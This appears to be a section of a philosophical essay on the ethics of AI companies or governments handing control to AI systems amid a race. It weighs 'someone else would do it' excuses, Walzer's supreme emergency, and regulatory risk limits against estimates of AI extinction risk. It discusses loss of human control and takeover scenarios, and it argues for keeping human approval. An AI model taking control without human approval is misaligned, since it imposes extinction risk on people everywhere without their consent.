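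The chemical weapons laboratory has one vacancy, so the scientist who takes it replaces somebody else. An AI race has no fixed number of places, so a company that hands over control to AI usually adds to the danger its rivals already pose. Holding back would make no difference only if somebody equally dangerous were certain to take the company's place, or if its customers and investors would move to its rivals and make them more dangerous by the same amount.

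Moral theories also differ on acts that truly change nothing. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* discusses Tony Blair's 2002 remark that another country would supply the arms if Britain did not, and argues that even a theory concerned only with consequences cannot justify this reasoning. Glover disagrees, provided that the side effects make no difference either. Taliaferro (2017) thinks utilitarianism leaves open the question of who should cause an injury that nobody can prevent.

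Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a good reason to reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, yet both people did wrong because their acts together killed him. By the same reasoning, two governments that each gave control to an obviously lethal AI system could not excuse themselves by saying that the other's system would have done the same harm.

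Lowering the total risk can be a real justification for a company to develop AI. If the developer that held back in the example were certain to be replaced by one with a 3% risk, the total would rise from 9.6% to 10.5%. Karnofsky uses this argument for keeping careful companies in the race. It requires evidence that the company is safer than whoever would replace it and that its presence does not speed up the others.

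It also requires counting the side effects. Glover's scientist could do more useful research elsewhere, and if he refused on principle, his colleagues might think less of weapons work. He could also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post led Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had stayed at Anthropic, to warn publicly of a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, as Mekelberg recounts in a newspaper column. Nobody can tell whether the warning reduced the danger, but a researcher who quietly took over Coxon's job would not have prompted it.

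Side effects can also build on one another, which Glover calls a spiral. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win and so attracts more voters. Companies could drop human approval in the same way, because each company that drops it makes the others feel less safe keeping it. Glover accepts that such effects will not always be decisive. For example, an unknown scientist with a large family and no other offers may have little reason to refuse the job. He also rejects the question "What if everyone did that?" as a general answer, because a country that disarms alone might be destroyed even if universal disarmament would be best.

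Glover's critics object that he leaves out fairness and integrity. He thinks it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others have to push harder, but not unfair to stay at home on election day, because nobody else has to do more. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) replies that failing to do one's share can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. A company that benefited from its rivals' restraint while abandoning its own could fairly be criticized on this ground, whatever its effect on the total risk.

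Bernard Williams raised the issue of integrity with a story about a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers will free nineteen if the traveller shoots one himself. Williams thought the answer was not obvious, because it matters that the traveller would be the killer, but he did not say that the traveller should refuse. Glover replies that other people would die so that the traveller could keep his hands clean. A developer that uses a dangerous AI system to forestall a worse one is in a similar position. But the captives beg the traveller to accept, whereas the people an AI developer would endanger have not asked it to do anything.

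A person may be to blame even for an act that makes things less bad. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists five conditions that philosophers have proposed for blame: moral agency, causing the harm, knowing about it, being free to act otherwise, and doing wrong. The leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly claim ignorance, since Aguirre points out that all three signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. They are also freer to act otherwise than a junior engineer who might lose both a job and a visa.

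*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that developers bear some responsibility for any military use of their systems that they could reasonably foresee, even if they did not want it. They might escape that responsibility by taking steps to make the use less likely. By this standard, a company that hands over control is not excused just because it was reluctant, but it counts in the company's favour if it worked seriously on an agreement that would have made the handover unnecessary.

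### Supreme emergency

Governments can also offer the excuse that their country will not survive unless they break the usual rules. The American philosopher Michael Walzer set out the best-known version of this argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), using Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency". Early in the Second World War, Britain bombed German cities to kill and terrorise civilians. Walzer normally forbids deliberate attacks on innocent people, but he thought this bombing might have been defensible while Britain fought alone and had no other way to stop the Nazis.

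The danger has to be imminent and of the gravest kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. If it is years away, there is still time to find another answer, and the prediction may be wrong. If an ordinary defeat were grave enough, every losing army could use the excuse. Walzer thought the emergency had passed well before the bombing killed most of its German civilian victims. He also held that leaders who override people's rights in a supreme emergency do something wrong and bear the guilt for it, even when they have to do it.

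A rival's lead in AI does not meet this standard merely because it might later become dangerous. The permanent worldwide dictatorship that Aschenbrenner fears could be grave enough, and it would be imminent if a hostile government were about to gain the means to disarm its enemies and clearly intended to do so. The evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is weak for now, and cautious governments still have time to seek an agreement.

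Supporters of a handover could reply to Walzer's test that AI might improve so fast that by the time the danger was imminent, it would be too late to respond. This objection is serious, and it supports preparing early, for instance by building defences and rehearsing emergency decisions. But a country can do that while people keep the authority to approve what its AI systems do.

Walzer's argument also covers a much smaller danger to outsiders than a handover to AI would create. British bombers endangered German civilians to save Britain and the rest of Europe. A handover with a 10% chance of causing extinction would endanger the country it was supposed to save and every neutral one, with 800 million expected deaths. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed worse, much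 as some people said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. A person can accept that risk for herself, but an American who accepts it for a Brazilian is making him risk his life for somebody else's political freedom.

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for imposing a risk of extinction on everyone. Nuclear powers have endangered the rest of the world for decades without its consent. Walzer thought nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency permanent, and he reluctantly accepted deterrence because he saw no practical alternative. But nuclear powers can still dismantle their warheads, and they may have avoided nuclear war by luck. Rendall and colleagues observe that the absence of nuclear war so far has led societies to behave as if deterrence would work forever.

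People who helped create an emergency have less right to use it to justify their actions. Walzer applied this reasoning to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. The United States defended the bombing as an alternative to a bloody invasion of Japan, but an invasion seemed necessary largely because the United States insisted on unconditional surrender.

International law has a similar rule. Under articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may break an obligation out of necessity only if it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, or if breaking the obligation would seriously harm an essential interest of the international community. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the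 Danube, partly because Hungary had helped cause the situation. No treaty forbids giving control to AI, so these rules would not decide a court case about a handover, but they are a sensible moral standard.

Companies that promoted the story of a race with China would have trouble meeting this condition. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises leading proponents of AI for treating superintelligence as inevitable. If such predictions persuade investors and governments to hurry, the people who made the predictions share responsibility for the race.

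An AI developer that helped to start a race might still be right to use its systems against an attack, just as an arsonist should still carry people out of the burning building. But the developer should not be the one to decide that the emergency is real, since it has an interest in saying so.

### Limits for aircraft and nuclear power

Regulators have had to decide how much risk other dangerous industries may impose on people. In Britain, the upper limit for a hazardous industry, including nuclear power, is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing any given member of the public. American regulators want a nuclear plant to add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death, which comes to about 1 in 2 million a year. A technical failure that would crash an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

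In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, psychologist Michael Noetel (2026) of the University of Queensland compares the risks of AI and flying. He gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million, and quotes forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. His headline figure mixes risks per flight, deaths per year and the chance of a catastrophe this century, and he does not show how he combined them. The table converts the figures to yearly risks for one person, assuming AI risks are spread evenly over time.

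| Danger | Risk as stated | Risk of death per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial flights | 1 in 30 million per flight | 1 in 3 million with ten flights a year |
| American nuclear plant, goal for its neighbours | 0.1% of other accident risk | About 1 in 2 million |
| British hazardous industry, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI, forecasters' lowest figure | 2% by 2100 | About 1 in 3,700 if the catastrophe kills everyone |
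| AI, Hubinger | 10% within a decade | About 1 in 95 |

A person would have to take more than 850 flights every day to match Hubinger's figure, which is about a hundred times the British limit. The forecasters' lowest figure is less than three times the limit, and would fall below it if the catastrophe killed only a third of humanity.

Some company leaders' estimates cannot be used for such a comparison. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports estimates of 10–25% from Amodei and 10–30% from Musk, but its list gives no common time span and mixes extinction with permanent disempowerment. If Amodei's 10% referred only to extinction and covered the next century, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 950. If it covered only ten years, the yearly risk would be ten times as high.

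Aviation figures come from counting crashes, whereas the AI figures are opinions, and Hubinger's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But regulators require an operator to show that a reactor's risk is low enough before starting it, even if nobody has proved the reactor dangerous. An AI developer who thinks the risk of extinction might be 10% cannot show that.

The estimates also cover the total danger from AI, but a decision on a handover should depend on how much danger it would add. If a permanent handover added 0.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, that increase would equal the British limit for one person over 50 years. But that limit is meant for accidents that leave survivors. British guidance treats a single accident that could kill 50 people as intolerable if its chance is higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. A danger to eight billion people should meet a far stricter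 standard.

The Manhattan Project offers one precedent for setting such a standard. Its physicists did not ask the public either, but they did check whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. (Other physicists thought the calculations had ruled out ignition entirely.) Hubinger's estimate is about 33,000 times Compton's limit.

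### What the public would accept

Unusually, Noetel's 2025 survey of 933 Australians covered trade-offs. According to his summary, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. By contrast, under Bostrom's undiscounted model, a risk of up to 33% would be acceptable for those extra years alone.

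The other half presumably included people who would accept the gamble, so the survey is not evidence of a consensus. Answers to hypothetical questions may also change when a delay does visible harm, such as when a parent dies waiting for a treatment. The finding that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation is less informative, because survey respondents can ask for safety without giving anything up.

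Only 23% of the respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. When they had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. These answers support giving governments the power to set limits, but they do not show that Australians would let the US or Chinese government accept a risk of extinction on their behalf.

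American opinion is more mixed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,519 adults online in October 2025 and found that they saw both risks and benefits in AI. Their views did not differ sharply by party. That may make legislation easier to pass, but it means the result of an American election is currently little evidence of how much AI risk voters accept.

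Survey estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard discussion, surveyed before it began, put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most, so a government could not treat a few public meetings as a fair test of opinion.

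Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global ban but had not signed, mainly because he was unsure how much public support to require beyond ordinary democratic decisions. Ordinary legislation seems enough for a reversible use of AI, such as managing one country's power grid. A permanent handover of control that endangers people everywhere would need at least the agreement of many governments, after a public debate in which people knew the estimated risk and could still reject the handover.
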